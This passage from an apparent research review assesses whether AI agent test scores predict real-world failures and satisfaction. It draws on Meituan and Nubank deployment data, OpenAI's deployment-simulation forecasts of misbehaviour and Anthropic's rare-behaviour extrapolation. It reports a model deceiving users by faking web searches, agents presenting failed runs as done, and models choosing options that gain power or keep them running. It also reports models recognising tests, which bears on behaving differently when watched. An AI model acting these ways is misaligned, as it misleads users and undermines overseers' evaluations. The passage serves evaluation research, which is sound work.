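Nubank had also used the test scores to drop unpromising versions. Such screening usually weakens a correlation by removing the low scorers. If scores and ratings had a correlation of 0.7 across all versions, the correlation among the better-scoring half would be about 0.5. Screening therefore doesn't explain Nubank's result, but the agents' growing abilities might. The first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff, while later ones could track a delivery and order a replacement card. Almost any sensible test would have ranked the later versions higher, and customers would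 have preferred them anyway.

A fairer comparison is between two versions that differed mainly in their underlying model. The version built on GPT-5 had lower failure rates than the one built on GPT-4.1 on nearly every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of versions.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives full figures for a food-delivery agent at Meituan. Each version of the agent handled the same 559 simulated cases. A program checked whether the agent took the right actions, and a separate inspection checked the conversations for errors. Meituan then gave each version part of its real traffic while GPT-5.4 handled the rest. The last column shows the difference in the share of four- and five-star ratings.

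| Version | Simulated cases passed | Error rate on inspection | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 points |

The combined score is the average of the pass rate and 100% minus the error rate. It ranks the six versions in nearly the same order as customer satisfaction does, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). But Meituan releases a version only if its combined score is at least as high as its predecessor's, so the score can't fall from one version to the next. Later versions mostly satisfied customers more, and the version number has the same rank correlation with satisfaction.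 The data therefore can't show that the combined score predicts satisfaction any better than release order does.

V1 is the exception, because its combined score rose by 1.1 points while its satisfaction gap widened. This may be chance, since few customers leave ratings. The published p-value of 0.03 for V0's gap implies a standard error of about two points.

One score alone can also mislead. GPT-5.4 passed 96.8% of the simulated cases, more than V5, but customers were at least as satisfied with V5, and inspection found fewer than half as many errors with V5.

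Meituan's study has the basic design of predictive validation, and running both models at once prevents a busy holiday or a change to the scaffold from distorting the comparison. Its main weaknesses are the small number of versions and the choice of outcome, because a customer may give five stars for a refund that the company's policy forbids.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a more direct outcome, the rate of critical errors in real conversations. After a support agent passes offline tests and an A/B test, people review segments of its conversations, with a target of critical errors in fewer than 5% of them. If a company published these error rates and the earlier test scores for many versions, researchers could check the scores against failures instead of satisfaction. *AgentPulse* (2026) reports that a score based on benchmarks and public sentiment has correlations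 of 0.44 to 0.52 with three signs of adoption, such as installations. Adoption is a weaker substitute for error rates because people can adopt an agent that often fails.

### Forecasts from past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The forecast rate for each kind is the share of replies that get that label. After the release, the same grading model labels the new model's real replies to give the observed rate.

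The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated the method after that model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, which even a crude forecast would get right. The crudest forecast is that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours and was no better on average (p = 0.66). OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that have caused trouble before. The simulation beat forecasts from these tests on six of the nine behaviours they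 cover.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor for the larger changes, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. Better evidence for the simulation is that, across the releases, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 84% of the larger changes.

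The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users had asked, but large errors remained. They therefore attribute the errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

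Agents depend on their environment far more than chatbots do, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original record, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on this work, but they compared simulated with observed rates only for GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations.

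The GPT-5.4 study comes close to full predictive validation for chat, and it includes a simple baseline. But it validates a way of sampling requests, not any measure of consistency or robustness. The forecast and the observed rate also depend on the same grading model, so if that model misses most cases of some misbehaviour, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

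A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for estimating such risks from far fewer requests.

The method uses the fact that a request can be risky even if the model's first answer is harmless. If the model would answer it harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly not reveal this. The researchers therefore estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful one. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one request in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

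−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

and fit c and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has a p above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. The left side of the formula is then 9.21 for n = 100 and 6.91 for n = 1,000, so it falls by a quarter when n grows tenfold. At that rate, it reaches 3.89 for n = 100,000, which corresponds to a p of 2.1%. A developer could therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts, although no request in the test came near that level.

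Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size and model they tried, that fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For both figures to hold, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The errors are less striking in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates, made up 34% of the forecasts.

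The forecasts were more accurate when the model had to choose between two actions, one of which gave it more power or kept it running. Across 100,000 sets of instructions, the highest probability of the unwanted choice differed from the forecast by an average of 0.05.

These experiments test the extrapolation but not its accuracy in real use. A language model wrote the requests for both the small test and the simulated deployment, so both sets came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users' requests differ from these. Applying the method to agents would also require running each task many times to estimate how likely it is to fail.

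### Measures with no field test

Two searches of research preprints found no study that correlates pass^k, robustness or calibration scores with agents' failures in real use. The searches didn't cover company reports or news, and a company may have made such a comparison without publishing it.

Some researchers check instead whether scores on one test predict scores on another. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent's rank on known tasks and its rank on new ones. They cite a contest with 149 teams in which agents handled industrial maintenance. Among 20 teams in the planning part, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69. Among 13 teams in the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the true value could lie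 anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues consider the evidence too thin to confirm their position. The hidden tasks were also a test, so even a perfect correlation would not show how the agents perform at work.

Field studies are difficult for outside researchers because, as OpenAI acknowledges, AI companies usually can't share users' conversations, which are the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues tried their forecasting method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data, and 64% of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Outsiders can therefore learn something about chatbots from public data, but the researchers note that nobody has tested whether a public collection would work as well for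 agents.

Many failures also go unrecorded. Two thirds of the failed runs in Thinkingbox ended as if the work were done, and customers may not complain about such runs. Pan and colleagues found that the mistakes of an agent used in insurance are discovered only through later financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. If a company counts only reported failures, an agent that fails with an obvious error message can look worse than one that enters a wrong amount without any warning.

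Human review also hides failures. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases and another in 5%, and reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten. Customers then see error rates of 1% and 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 4,700 reviewed cases per agent, instead of 430 unreviewed ones. If the reviewers distrust the worse agent and catch 95% of its mistakes but only 80% of the other's, customers will see more errors from the better agent. A company can avoid this problem by recording what each agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

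Agents also change after testing. Meituan released six versions in less than three months, and engineers changed the scaffold between some of them. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept updating the model's instructions.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a test it recognises. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of runs from each set of traditional tests, including SWE-bench. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.
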